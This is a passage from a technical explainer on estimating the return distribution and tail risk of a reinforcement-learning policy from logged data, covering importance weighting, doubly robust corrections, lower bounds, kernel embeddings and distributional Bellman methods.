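$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[W^2]}$$

The mean squared weight here is $0.1 \times 25 + 0.9 \times 0.309 \approx 2.78$, so the effective sample size of 1,000 episodes is about 360. This overstates how precisely the log can be used to estimate the accident probability. Accidents happen only in episodes with a weight of 5, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 200 episodes of the target policy. Effective sample size is a single figure for the whole log, and the figure for the tail can be much smaller.

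### Totals above one

The highest value of the estimated CDF is the average weight, which equals 1 only in expectation. Suppose the log has 110 fast episodes instead of 100, an ordinary fluctuation. The average weight is then 1.044, and the estimated probability that the return is at most 7 is 104.4%.

The simplest fix is to clip the estimated CDF at 1. Since the true CDF never exceeds 1, clipping cannot increase the error at any threshold, although it makes the estimator slightly biased. But it doesn't change the lower tail, and it has no effect when the average weight is below 1.

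The other repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\bar F(\nu) = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, \mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\}}{\sum_i W_i}$$

This self-normalised estimator gives a cumulative distribution that always ends at exactly 1. If every episode had returned 6, the log with 110 fast episodes would give a mean of 6.27 with the plain weights and 6 with the normalised ones. Normalising introduces some bias, which shrinks as the log grows. With a single logged episode, for example, the weight cancels, and the estimate describes the behaviour policy instead of the policy being evaluated.

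Huang and colleagues compared the two versions on one-step problems built from classification datasets. The target policy chose labels with the probabilities of a trained classifier, and the behaviour policy did the same 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Over 500 runs, the self-normalised CDF was at least as accurate as the plain one. It is the better default, but it still gives a harm probability of zero if the log contains no accidents.

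Normalising can also hide a lack of coverage. If the target policy takes some new action 20% of the time and the log never contains it, the expected weight is 0.8, and the plain CDF is too low on average because the new action's outcomes are absent. Dividing by the sum of the weights fills the gap with outcomes of the other actions. Analysts should therefore check the average weight before normalising. An average well below 1 warns that the log may lack something the target policy does. An average close to 1 is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since a new action taken 0.5% of the time would go unnoticed. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) keeps the importance-weighted CDF for this situation and derives error bounds that do not assume coverage, so that policies can be chosen by a conservative estimate of their risk.

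### Estimating the CDF or its complement

An analyst can also estimate the probability that the return exceeds $\nu$ and subtract it from 1:

$$\hat F_S(\nu) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, \mathbf{1}\{G_i > \nu\}$$

The two routes give the same answer on unweighted data, but importance weights make them differ by the difference between the average weight and 1. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* shows that, as a result, the two routes have different amounts of noise in each tail.

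The reason follows from the variance of an average. For independent episodes from one behaviour policy,

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat F(\nu)] = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[W^2\, \mathbf{1}\{G \le \nu\}\big] - F(\nu)^2\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat F_S(\nu)] = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[W^2\, \mathbf{1}\{G > \nu\}\big] - (1 - F(\nu))^2\Big)$$

Deep in the lower tail, few episodes have returns at or below $\nu$, so the first formula includes only their squared weights, while the second includes nearly all the squared weights in the log. In the running example at $\nu = -93$, the direct estimate has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the complement has one of 0.042. For a log with 110 fast episodes and one accident, the direct estimate of the accident probability is 0.005 and the complement gives −0.039. With 90 fast episodes and one accident, the complement gives 0.049, almost ten times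 the true value. In the upper tail, the complement has the smaller standard deviation.

For returns, where harm is in the lower tail, the direct CDF is therefore normally better. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* appears to recommend the opposite, stating that "under reward distributions" the complement gives less noisy estimates for risk measures that emphasise the lower tail. This conflicts with the paper's variance formula, whose first term is small where the CDF is close to zero.

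The paper's advice seems to come from its experiment on Cliffwalk, a grid in which an agent walks past a cliff. The outcomes there are costs, 1 for each step and 100 for a fall, so harm is in the upper tail. The complement did far better for CVaR, as the formula predicts. The advice is correct for costs but has to be reversed for returns.

The complement is sometimes less noisy even in the lower tail, because the noise depends on where the large weights fall as well as on how many episodes lie in the tail. Suppose one action always caused the harm, and the target policy took it 0.5% of the time against 0.1% for the behaviour policy. All other episodes would have weights very close to 1, so the complement would be less noisy.

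The paper also offers a combined estimator, which at each threshold uses whichever of the two estimates has the smaller sample variance. In the Cliffwalk test it never did worse than either estimate alone. But it can miss rare harm. If the log contains no accident, every term in the direct estimate at −93 is zero, so its sample variance is also zero. The combined estimator then uses the direct estimate and gives a risk of zero. With self-normalised weights, the two estimates are equal, so there is no need to choose between them.

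### Long episodes

Importance weights multiply along an episode, and so do their mean squares if the steps are independent. Suppose that at each step the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the target policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.34. The mean squared weight is then 1.1 per step, which costs only about a tenth of the effective sample size. After 100 steps it is

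$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$$

An analyst would need roughly 13,800 logged episodes to match the information in one episode of the target policy. The weights in the running example have a mean square of 2.78, and over ten independent decisions the mean square of their product exceeds 27,000.

An episode in which the behaviour policy took each action 50 times has a weight of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. Only about 4% of episodes have a weight above 1, but the expected weight is still 1, so a very small number of episodes with enormous weights must bring the average up. A typical log contains none of these episodes, so the effective sample size computed from it can be much too high.

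Deterministic target policies are an extreme case. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* notes that one action the target policy would not have taken gives the whole episode a weight of zero, even if the two policies agree everywhere else. If the behaviour policy matches the target's choice 95% of the time, about one episode in 28,500 still has a nonzero weight after 200 steps.

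An analyst estimating the mean return can partly remedy this by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions do not affect that reward. This does not work for the CDF, because whether a return falls below $\nu$ depends on all the rewards together, and the indicator cannot be split into one part per step. The paper writes the estimator as a recursion over steps, but unrolling the recursion brings back the weight of the full episode.

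### Could a cleverer estimator avoid this?

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* gives a partial answer in the form of a minimax lower bound, which is a limit on how well any estimator can do on its worst problem. If $n$ is at least a constant times $W_{\max}^2 / \mathbb{E}_\beta[W^2]$, where $W_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, then

$$\inf_{\hat F}\, \sup_{F}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_\nu |\hat F(\nu) - F(\nu)|\Big] \;\ge\; c\, \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[W^2]}{n}}$$

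Here $c$ is a fixed positive constant, the infimum runs over all estimators and the outer supremum over all possible return distributions. The paper also proves that the clipped importance-sampling estimator achieves an error of this order. Because of the lower bound, any method of clipping, normalising or otherwise processing the same data will fail to improve on this rate for at least some problems. A similar bound holds for CVaR, with the additional factor $D/\alpha$. The $1/\alpha$ growth in CVaR error found earlier is therefore unavoidable in the worst case.

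The proof, however, treats each complete trajectory as a separate action in a one-step problem, with its own return distribution, so data on one trajectory provide no information about any other. In a Markov process, two trajectories that pass through the same state have the same distribution of future outcomes from there, and an estimator that uses this fact can learn about one from the other. Chandak and colleagues write that exponential growth may be unavoidable when the environment is not Markov. The bound applies to reweighting whole episodes, so methods that add a model or learn from single steps may avoid it.

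Almost any log is large enough to meet the condition on $n$ in the running example, where $W_{\max}^2/\mathbb{E}_\beta[W^2]$ is 9. In the 100-step example the ratio is about $5 \times 10^{19}$, and no real log will meet the condition. For smaller logs, the proof gives a different limit, which includes the target policy's total probability of following trajectories that the behaviour policy would be unlikely to produce even once in $n$ episodes. The main difficulty with long episodes is then a practical loss of coverage, even though every action has a positive probability.

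### Tests of the estimator

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on three simulated problems. The first was an open-source version of a type-1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is one day, and the policy sets two parameters of the formula for the insulin dose before a meal. The second was a recommender system in which the reward represents a user's interest in the recommended item. The third was a gridworld navigation task with a partly hidden state and data from two behaviour policies.

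On all three, the paper reports accurate estimates of the CDF, mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR. The CDF plots use about 95,000 episodes each and summarise 30 repetitions. The paper also puts confidence bands around the estimates. The bounds on variance and CVaR needed more data to tighten than those on the median, because variance and CVaR depend more on the tails.

These conditions were favourable. In each problem the behaviour policy was a mixture of the target policy and random choice, with the target making up at least half. Its probability for any action was therefore at least half the target's, so no single decision could have a weight above 2. The fast action in the running example has a weight of 5, which makes it a harder case. The tests also were not designed around a rare disaster. They show that UnO recovers the general shape of a return distribution from plentiful, well-matched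 data, but they provide little evidence about accidents that occur once in hundreds of episodes.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* also used a diabetes simulator, with a reward at each step that depended on whether the patient's blood glucose was too high, too low or within limits. Episodes in this problem and in Cliffwalk could last up to 200 steps, and the paper attributes the reweighting estimators' difficulties on both to this long horizon. Estimators that combined the weights with a model of outcomes had smaller errors on both problems.

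## How can a model of outcomes make the estimate less noisy?

Reweighting uses only the return and weight of each episode, but the log usually holds more information. For example, if the fast action is dangerous mainly on icy roads, an analyst who knows this can estimate how dangerous it would have been on every icy trip in the log, including those on which the vehicle drove steadily.

An outcome model $M(\nu \mid s, a)$ uses such knowledge to predict $F(\nu \mid s, a)$, the true probability that the return is at or below $\nu$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Analysts can fit the model to the log, or take it from a simulator or expert studies.

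### The direct method

For one-step decisions, the direct method averages the model's predictions over the logged states, using the target policy's action probabilities:

$$\hat F_{\mathrm{DM}}(\nu) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_\pi(\nu \mid S_i), \qquad M_\pi(\nu \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, M(\nu \mid s, a)$$

The estimate uses no importance weights, so it usually has little noise. Its bias is the average of $M - F$ over the states and actions of the target policy. A model fitted to the log is most accurate for the actions the behaviour policy often took, which may not be the ones that matter for the target policy.

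In the running example, the target policy takes the fast action 50% of the time. Suppose the model smooths away rare events and gives that action an accident probability of 0.002 instead of 0.01. The direct method then estimates the target policy's probability of harm as 0.001 instead of 0.005, and its CVaR at 5% as about 4.0 instead of −3.9. If the form of the model causes the smoothing, a larger log won't remove these errors.

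### Correcting the model with the data

Huang and colleagues keep the model's prediction as a baseline and use the logged outcomes to correct it. Their doubly robust estimator is

$$\hat F_{\mathrm{DR}}(\nu) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ M_\pi(\nu \mid S_i) + W_i \big( \mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\} - M(\nu \mid S_i, A_i) \big) \Big]$$

The first term is the direct method. The round brackets contain the difference between what happened in the episode and what the model predicted for the action taken. The weight $W_i$ makes these differences representative of the target policy.

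With the flawed model and the log of 1,000 episodes from the previous section, the calculation at $\nu = -93$ is:

| Episode | Number | Prediction $M_\pi$ | Weighted correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 900 | 0.001 | 0.556 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.001 |
| Fast, no accident | 99 | 0.001 | 5 × (0 − 0.002) = −0.01 | −0.009 |
| Fast, accident | 1 | 0.001 | 5 × (1 − 0.002) = 4.99 | 4.991 |

The average of the totals is 0.005, the correct value, although the model was wrong by a factor of five.

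### Why one correct ingredient is enough

If nobody recorded the behaviour policy's action probabilities, the analyst has to use estimates $\hat\beta$. In a given state, the correction then has an expected value of

$$\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\beta(a \mid s)}\, \big[F(\nu \mid s, a) - M(\nu \mid s, a)\big]$$

Adding the model's prediction, subtracting the true CDF and averaging over states gives the bias:

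$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\right)\big(M - F\big)\right]$$

The first factor is zero if the action probabilities are correct, and the second is zero if the model is correct. The product is zero if either factor is zero, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

When the estimated behaviour policy and the outcome model are both slightly wrong, their errors are multiplied together. Suppose the analyst thinks the behaviour policy took the fast action 8% of the time instead of 10%, and also uses the flawed model. The expected estimate of the harm probability is 0.00625 with reweighting alone, 0.001 with the direct method and 0.006 with the doubly robust estimator, against a true value of 0.005. If the model had instead put the accident probability at 0.03, the doubly robust estimate would average 0.0025, further from the truth than reweighting alone. According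 to Huang and colleagues, the behaviour policy is often much easier to model accurately than the outcomes.

### Which noise the model removes

With correct action probabilities, the estimator's variance times $n$ has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[W^2 \sigma^2(\nu \mid S, A)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[F_\pi(\nu \mid S)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(W\,(F - M) \mid S\big)\Big]$$

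Here $\sigma^2 = F(1-F)$ is the variance of the outcome when the state and action are known, and $F_\pi$ averages $F$ over the target policy's actions. The parts come from chance in the outcomes, in which states occur, and in which actions the behaviour policy took. Plain reweighting has the same formula with $M = 0$, so the model affects only the last part.

How much this helps with rare harm depends on whether the danger can be predicted from the state. In the running example, 1% of fast trips end in an accident for no recorded reason. If instead 1% of trips were icy and every fast trip on ice crashed, the overall accident rate would be the same, but a state that included ice would be enough to predict which fast trips crash.

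| At $\nu = -93$ | Unexplained accidents | Accidents only on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in outcomes | 0.0248 | 0 |
| Chance in states | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Chance in actions, reweighting | 0.0002 | 0.0225 |
| Chance in actions, correct model | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation for 1,000 episodes, reweighting | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Standard deviation for 1,000 episodes, correct model | 0.0050 | 0.0016 |

When nothing in the logged data explains which episodes end in accidents, even a perfect model barely reduces the noise. For example, if a log has 100 fast episodes and no accident, the doubly robust estimate of the harm probability is exactly zero, because the correction cancels the model's prediction of 0.005.

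On ice, by contrast, each trip in the log adds 0.5 to the sum whichever action the vehicle took, so the estimate no longer depends on how many accidents the log happens to contain. The model still has to learn that driving fast on ice causes crashes. About 37% of logs of this size contain no fast icy trip, and in those cases the model must learn this from another source, with no data in the log to correct it.

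The gain can be large elsewhere in the distribution. At the highest return, 7, the plain reweighting estimate is the average weight, which fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.042. Any sensible model predicts a probability of 1 that the return is at most 7, so the doubly robust estimate is exactly 1.

Huang and colleagues point out that the last part of the variance shrinks when the model's error is smaller than $F$, which they say is often the case in practice. This condition is harder to meet in the lower tail, where $F$ is small. If $F$ is 0.01, a model that is off by 0.03 can make the estimate noisier than using no model.

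### Estimates that are not valid CDFs

A CDF never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, but the subtraction in the doubly robust formula can make the estimate violate both conditions. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 20% of fast trips return 0 and that none end in an accident, and the log has 110 fast episodes, one of which ended in an accident. At $\nu = -93$ the estimate is 0.005. At $\nu = 0$ the model adds $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and the correction subtracts $5 \times 0.2 \times 110/1000 = 0.11$, so the estimate falls to −0.005.

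The repair that Huang and colleagues analyse replaces each value with the highest value reached so far, and then clips the result:

$$\hat F_{\mathrm{M}}(\nu) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\max_{\nu' \le \nu} \hat F_{\mathrm{DR}}(\nu'),\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

In the example, the repaired estimate stays at 0.005. Because the true CDF never decreases, this repair cannot increase the largest error over all thresholds. However, taking a running maximum can only raise the curve, which makes low outcomes look more likely. This errs on the side of caution when the outcomes are returns, but it makes a policy look safer when they are costs. Huang and colleagues mention other repairs, such as fitting the closest non-decreasing curve, and leave open which is best.

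### Tests on one-step problems

Huang and colleagues tested the estimator on the classification problems from the previous section. They split each dataset in two, fitted a model on each half, used each model on the other half and averaged the results. Checking a model against the outcomes it was fitted to would make its errors look too small, and the split avoids this.

On PageBlocks, where the model was fairly accurate, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as reweighting to reach the same CDF error. On OptDigits, the model was poor when data were scarce, and the doubly robust estimator did worse than reweighting. For the mean, variance and CVaR, it did better than reweighting only above about 1,000 samples. Tests on nine datasets, with a behaviour policy closer to the target, showed the same general pattern.

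On OptDigits, the direct method had a competitive CDF error but relatively poor risk estimates. A steady bias in the direct method's model is a more likely cause than the one Huang and colleagues suggest, which is that the method's CDF was inaccurate in the regions that matter for risk. Such inaccuracy can occur, as the smoothed accident model shows, but here the reward was 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, so the true CDF had only one unknown height, and any error in that height carried directly into the mean. The tests show that a model can reduce the amount of data needed, but not that it can find a dangerous tail, because a two-valued reward includes no rare, severe outcome.

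### Extending the correction to long episodes

In longer episodes, the return from step $t$ onwards is at or below $\nu$ exactly when the return from the next step is at or below $(\nu - R_t)/\gamma$. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* uses this relation to correct the model at every step, working backwards from the end of the episode:

$$\hat F_t(\nu) = M_t(\nu \mid S_t) + w_t \left[ \hat F_{t+1}\!\left(\frac{\nu - R_t}{\gamma}\right) - M_t(\nu \mid S_t, A_t) \right]$$

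Here $w_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at step $t$, and $M_t(\nu \mid S_t)$ averages the model over the target policy's actions. After the last step, $\hat F_T(\nu)$ is 1 if $\nu \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The final estimate is the average of $\hat F_0(\nu)$ over the logged episodes. To build the model, the paper estimates the environment's transitions and rewards from the log, then calculates the target policy's return distribution in that estimated environment.

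Unrolling the recursion makes it easier to interpret. Let $\nu_t$ be what remains of the threshold at step $t$, so that $\nu_0 = \nu$ and $\nu_{t+1} = (\nu_t - R_t)/\gamma$, and let $W_{0:t}$ be the product of the ratios up to step $t$. Then

$$\hat F_0(\nu) = M_0(\nu \mid S_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} W_{0:t} \Big[ M_{t+1}(\nu_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}) - M_t(\nu_t \mid S_t, A_t) \Big]$$

with the actual result in place of the forecast $M_T$. Each bracket is the change in the forecast once the next reward and state are known. In the earlier example of a vehicle that may skid, the forecast probability of an accident is 0.01 before a skid and 0.10 after it, so the skid contributes 0.09 times the weight so far. The accident itself then contributes 0.90 times the weight at that point.

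A model can therefore help with long episodes. The weights still grow, but they multiply changes in the forecast, which are small if the model is good and the environment is predictable. When the target policy is deterministic, plain reweighting discards any episode in which the two policies disagree, but the doubly robust estimator keeps the corrections from the steps before the first disagreement. If the behaviour policy matches the target's choice 95% of the time, there are 19 such steps on average. For a disaster at step 150, though, very few episodes match the target policy for long enough to correct the model, so the estimate depends mostly on whether the model predicted the disaster.

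### A floor on the noise

A Cramér-Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* derives one for the CDF at each threshold. In the notation above, it is

$$\frac{1}{n} \left( \mathrm{Var}\big[F_0(\nu \mid S_0)\big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[ W_{0:t}^2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(F_{t+1}(\nu_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}) \mid S_t, A_t, \nu_t\big) \Big] \right)$$

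The bound includes the variance from random starting states, rewards and transitions, which no model can remove, but not the variance from the logged actions. The doubly robust estimator reaches the bound when its model is perfect and approaches it as the model improves.

For a single decision, the bound equals the first two parts of the variance given earlier, so no unbiased estimator can have a standard deviation below 0.0050 for an accident probability of 0.005 with unexplained accidents and 1,000 episodes. The formula also still contains the squared weights. In the previous section's example of 100 mildly mismatched steps, chance in the last step's outcome is multiplied by a mean squared weight of about 13,800.

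This lower bound on variance does not apply to biased estimators such as the direct method, which often has a smaller variance. The proof also covers only finite problems in which each state can occur at only one step, and it assumes that the total reward so far identifies the path taken. If several paths lead to the same state with the same total, an estimator could pool their data and might get a variance below the bound.

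### Tests over 200 steps

The paper compared the estimators on its two 200-step problems, Cliffwalk and the diabetes simulator. In Cliffwalk, each step carried a 5% chance of a push towards the cliff. The paper deliberately set the model's horizon to 201 steps instead of 200, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. In the diabetes problem, the policy chose among six insulin doses. The reward was +1 for blood glucose within limits, −1 for high and −2 for low. The state was continuous, so the model used a coarse discretisation, and the test was repeated 100 times.

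In both problems, the doubly robust estimator and a variant with self-normalised weights estimated the CDF and the risk measures with lower error than every reweighting estimator. With very little data, the direct method was sometimes even more accurate.

Outcomes in Cliffwalk are costs, so the best ones are in the lower tail of the distribution and the falls are in the upper tail. The direct method did well on the best outcomes because it modelled the lower tail accurately, but it was least accurate about the falls. The weighted corrections made up for this because the log contained enough bad episodes. The CVaR in these tests averaged the worst quarter of episodes, so the tests provide little evidence about much rarer disasters.

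### Outcomes that are not single numbers

A CDF requires outcomes that can be put in order. A medical scan or a record of several symptoms has no natural order, and reducing it to one number may discard the harm of interest. Kernel methods avoid this by using a similarity function $k(y, y')$, called a kernel, instead. A common choice for numbers is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-(y - y')^2 / 2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is its width. The mean embedding of a distribution is the function

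$$\mu(\cdot) = \mathbb{E}\big[k(\cdot, Y)\big]$$

which gives the average similarity between any point and a random outcome $Y$. With a Gaussian kernel, two distributions have the same embedding only if they are identical. A linear kernel, $k(y, y') = y y'$, preserves only the mean.

The distance between two embeddings, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different the distributions are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')]$$

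Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other.

*Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to treatments. To estimate how treated patients would have fared without treatment, it fits a model to untreated patients that predicts the embedding of the outcome from a patient's characteristics, then averages the model's predictions over the treated patients. This is a direct method with an embedding in place of a CDF. It requires that the recorded characteristics include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and that the two groups cover the same range of characteristics.

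Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, extended the approach to policies that choose among many actions and added the doubly robust correction. Their estimator has the same form as the doubly robust CDF, with $k(\cdot, Y_i)$ in place of the indicator and a model of the embedding in place of $M$. Under their smoothness assumptions, the error of the direct version shrinks at best like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times the data. The error of the doubly robust version can shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, so that halving it takes 4 times the data. This happens if, for example, the errors in the outcome model and in the estimated action probabilities each shrink like $n^{-1/4}$.

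### Testing whether two policies differ

Zenati and colleagues also built a test for whether two target policies would produce the same outcome distribution. It splits the log in half and fits the models separately on each half. For every record, it calculates the difference between the two policies' doubly robust terms. It then measures how well each difference in one half aligns with the average difference in the other half. If the distributions are the same, the average alignment divided by its standard error approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A large positive value is evidence that they differ. The split is essential because the test was badly calibrated without it.

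The simulations covered four scenarios, with 100 runs of each, and used five patient characteristics, a continuous treatment and a significance level of 5%. When the two policies were identical, the doubly robust test was well calibrated. In the other three scenarios, one policy had shifted treatments, a half-and-half mixture of two opposite shifts, or a half-and-half mixture in which only one half was shifted. In all three, the doubly robust test detected the difference more often than a reweighted kernel test or a test of the mean alone. With 400 records, it took about 0.02 seconds, while the other tests took 4 seconds or more because they reshuffled the data 10,000 times.

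Zenati and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated action probabilities may have hurt the other tests in the shifted-treatment scenario. A simpler explanation for the test of the mean is that there is no difference in means to detect in any of the scenarios. According to their appendix, the simulated patient characteristics average zero, so shifting their influence on treatment changes the spread of outcomes but leaves the mean at zero.

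A kernel distance measures how much two outcome distributions differ, not how harmful the difference is. With a Gaussian kernel of width 10, the distance between always returning 7 and always returning 6 is about 0.10. The distance between always returning 7 and the fast action is about 0.014, so losing one point on every trip counts seven times as much as a 1% chance of losing 100. An accident that lost 10,000 points would give the same 0.014, because the kernel's similarity between 7 and −93 is already almost zero. The test is suited to checking whether a new policy changes outcomes, but it doesn't show which policy is worse, so an analyst who finds a difference still needs a tail measure to judge it.

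## How can the distribution be learned from single steps instead of whole episodes?

The weight of a whole episode is a product of ratios, one per step, so the variance of reweighting can grow exponentially with the horizon. Methods that learn from single steps avoid this product. They treat each logged step as evidence of how the environment responds to an action in a state, which doesn't depend on the policy that chose the action. They then chain steps together, using the target policy to choose the action at each next state.

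### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $G(s,a)$ be the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. The distributional Bellman equation is

$$G(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma\, G(S', A'), \qquad A' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S')$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, and the $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution.

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the return from the next step onwards is 0 with probability 0.9 or −10 with probability 0.1. The return is then $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ with probability 0.9, or $1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$ with probability 0.1. The ordinary Bellman equation uses only means, so it turns the next mean of −1 into a mean of 0.1, which isn't enough to recover the possible return of −8.

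When several next states or actions are possible, the equation mixes their return distributions in proportion to their probabilities rather than averaging the returns. If one next state always returns 0 and another always returns −10, the mixture has two spikes with nothing between them.

Because $G$ appears on both sides of the equation, an analyst usually solves it by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. If episodes have a fixed number of steps, a single pass from the last step back to the first is enough.

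### Why the updates converge, and in which distance

Repeated updates converge if each one multiplies the distance between any two guesses by no more than a fixed factor below 1. This property is called contraction, and whether an update has it depends on the measure of distance between distributions.

The Wasserstein distance compares quantiles:

$$W_p(F, H) = \left( \int_0^1 \big| F^{-1}(u) - H^{-1}(u) \big|^p\, du \right)^{1/p}$$

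With $p = 1$, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, guessing that the next return is always 0 gives an error of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. After the update, the guess is always 1 while the true return is 1 or −8, so the error is $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. Adding the reward shifts both distributions equally, discounting by 0.9 shrinks the distance between them, and mixing over next states cannot increase it. After 50 updates, at most about 0.5% of the original error remains.

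Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example it is 0.1 both before and after the update, because shifting and shrinking the returns doesn't change how much probability is in the wrong place. Repeating the update therefore isn't guaranteed to reduce an error in total variation.

Off-policy data add a further difficulty because an update can increase the average error over the logged states. The classical proof of contraction concerns the error in the worst state, but a model fitted to a log has a small error only on average. Suppose that 99% of logged steps start in state A and 1% in state B, and that the target policy always moves from A to B, where the episode ends after one more step. A guess that is correct at A and wrong by 1 at B has an average error of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, one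 update corrects B but creates an error of 0.9 at A, so the average error rises to $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$.

Wu and colleagues solve this by averaging over the states and actions that the target policy visits, discounting later visits. One more step under the target policy leads only to states already in this average and increases their weight by a factor of at most $1/\gamma$. The update then contracts by a factor of $\gamma^{1 - 1/(2p)}$, which is about 0.95 for $p = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The coverage condition connects this average to the average over the log.

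### Histograms and quantiles

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution for every state and action, so each method uses a simplified representation. The histogram method, which Bellemare and colleagues used on Atari games in 2017, fixes a grid of returns and learns the probability of each. Updated returns seldom land on the grid, so the method splits their probability between neighbouring points. On a grid with a spacing of 5, the 10% probability at −8 becomes 6% at −10 and 4% at −5. This split preserves the mean but lowers CVaR at 5% from −8 to −10.

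The quantile method, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes a set of probability levels and learns the return at each. It minimises the quantile loss

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u \le 0\})$$

where $u$ is the outcome minus the prediction. At $\tau = 0.05$, a prediction one point too high costs 0.95 and a prediction one point too low costs 0.05, so the best prediction is the 5% quantile. This representation needs no grid of returns, but rare outcomes can fall between its levels. With 20 evenly spaced levels, the lowest is 0.025, and all 20 quantiles of the running example's fast action are 7. Its accidents, which have a probability of 0.01, have disappeared.

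### Fitted Likelihood Estimation, line by line

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Fitted Likelihood Estimation or FLE, works with any model that can both generate random returns for a given state and action and calculate how likely a given return is. Histograms qualify, as do mixtures of normal distributions. The log consists of single steps $(s, a, r, s')$, which the analyst divides into one batch per round. For discounted returns, each round does the following with every step in its batch:

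1. Draw a next action $a'$ from the target policy in state $s'$.
2. Draw a return $y$ from the previous round's model for $s'$ and $a'$.
3. Compute $z = r + \gamma y$ and store it with $s$ and $a$.

To end the round, the analyst fits a new model to the stored values by maximum likelihood, choosing the $f$ that maximizes $\sum \log f(z \mid s, a)$. If 1,000 similar steps have a reward of 1 and lead to the next-return distribution in the example, about 900 receive the value 1 and 100 receive −8, and the fit reproduces those proportions. After the last round, the analyst averages the model over the starting states and the target policy's first actions. For episodes of fixed length, the first round fits the final rewards, and each later round moves back one step, without discounting.

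Only the first of these operations uses the target policy, and none of them uses importance weights, so an analyst does not need to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating the mean return, is a special case. Let the model be a normal distribution with mean $g(s,a)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Its log-likelihood is

$$\log f(z \mid s,a) = -\frac{(z - g(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

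Maximising this minimises the squared error, so $g$ estimates the mean of $r + \gamma y$, as fitted Q-evaluation does. The analyst chooses the spread $\sigma$ of such a model, so the model's tail contains no information about risk. Wu and colleagues also point out that the histogram method's usual loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

### What FLE assumes and guarantees

The constant $C$ in FLE's coverage condition is at most the highest ratio between how often the target policy and the log visit the same state and action at a single step. An episode weight, by contrast, multiplies ratios over the whole path.

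The proof also requires completeness, which means that whenever the current model is in the chosen class, the exact result of the next update is too. This condition is easy to violate. If the class contains only normal distributions, an update that mixes two next states produces a two-humped distribution, which is not in the class. Allowing mixtures of two normals does not help, because the next update may need four. Wu and colleagues prove that completeness holds in some cases, including linear systems with quadratic costs, where every return distribution is normal.

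Under these assumptions, errors add up over an episode of $H$ steps instead of multiplying:

$$d_{TV}(\hat f, f_\pi) \le \sqrt{C} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \zeta_h$$

where $\zeta_h$ is the root-mean-square error of the fit at step $h$, measured on the log. For a finite class of models and $n$ logged steps, the total grows like $H^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithms. For discounted returns, the bound is in Wasserstein distance and shrinks like $n^{-1/(2p)}$.

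For CVaR at level $\alpha$, with rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues multiply the total variation error by $2H/\alpha$. (Half of that is enough, because the gap between two CDFs never exceeds their total variation distance, so the earlier constant of $D/\alpha$ applies with $D = H$.) Their final bound is

$$\frac{4 \sqrt{C}\, H^{2.5}}{\alpha} \sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{n}}$$

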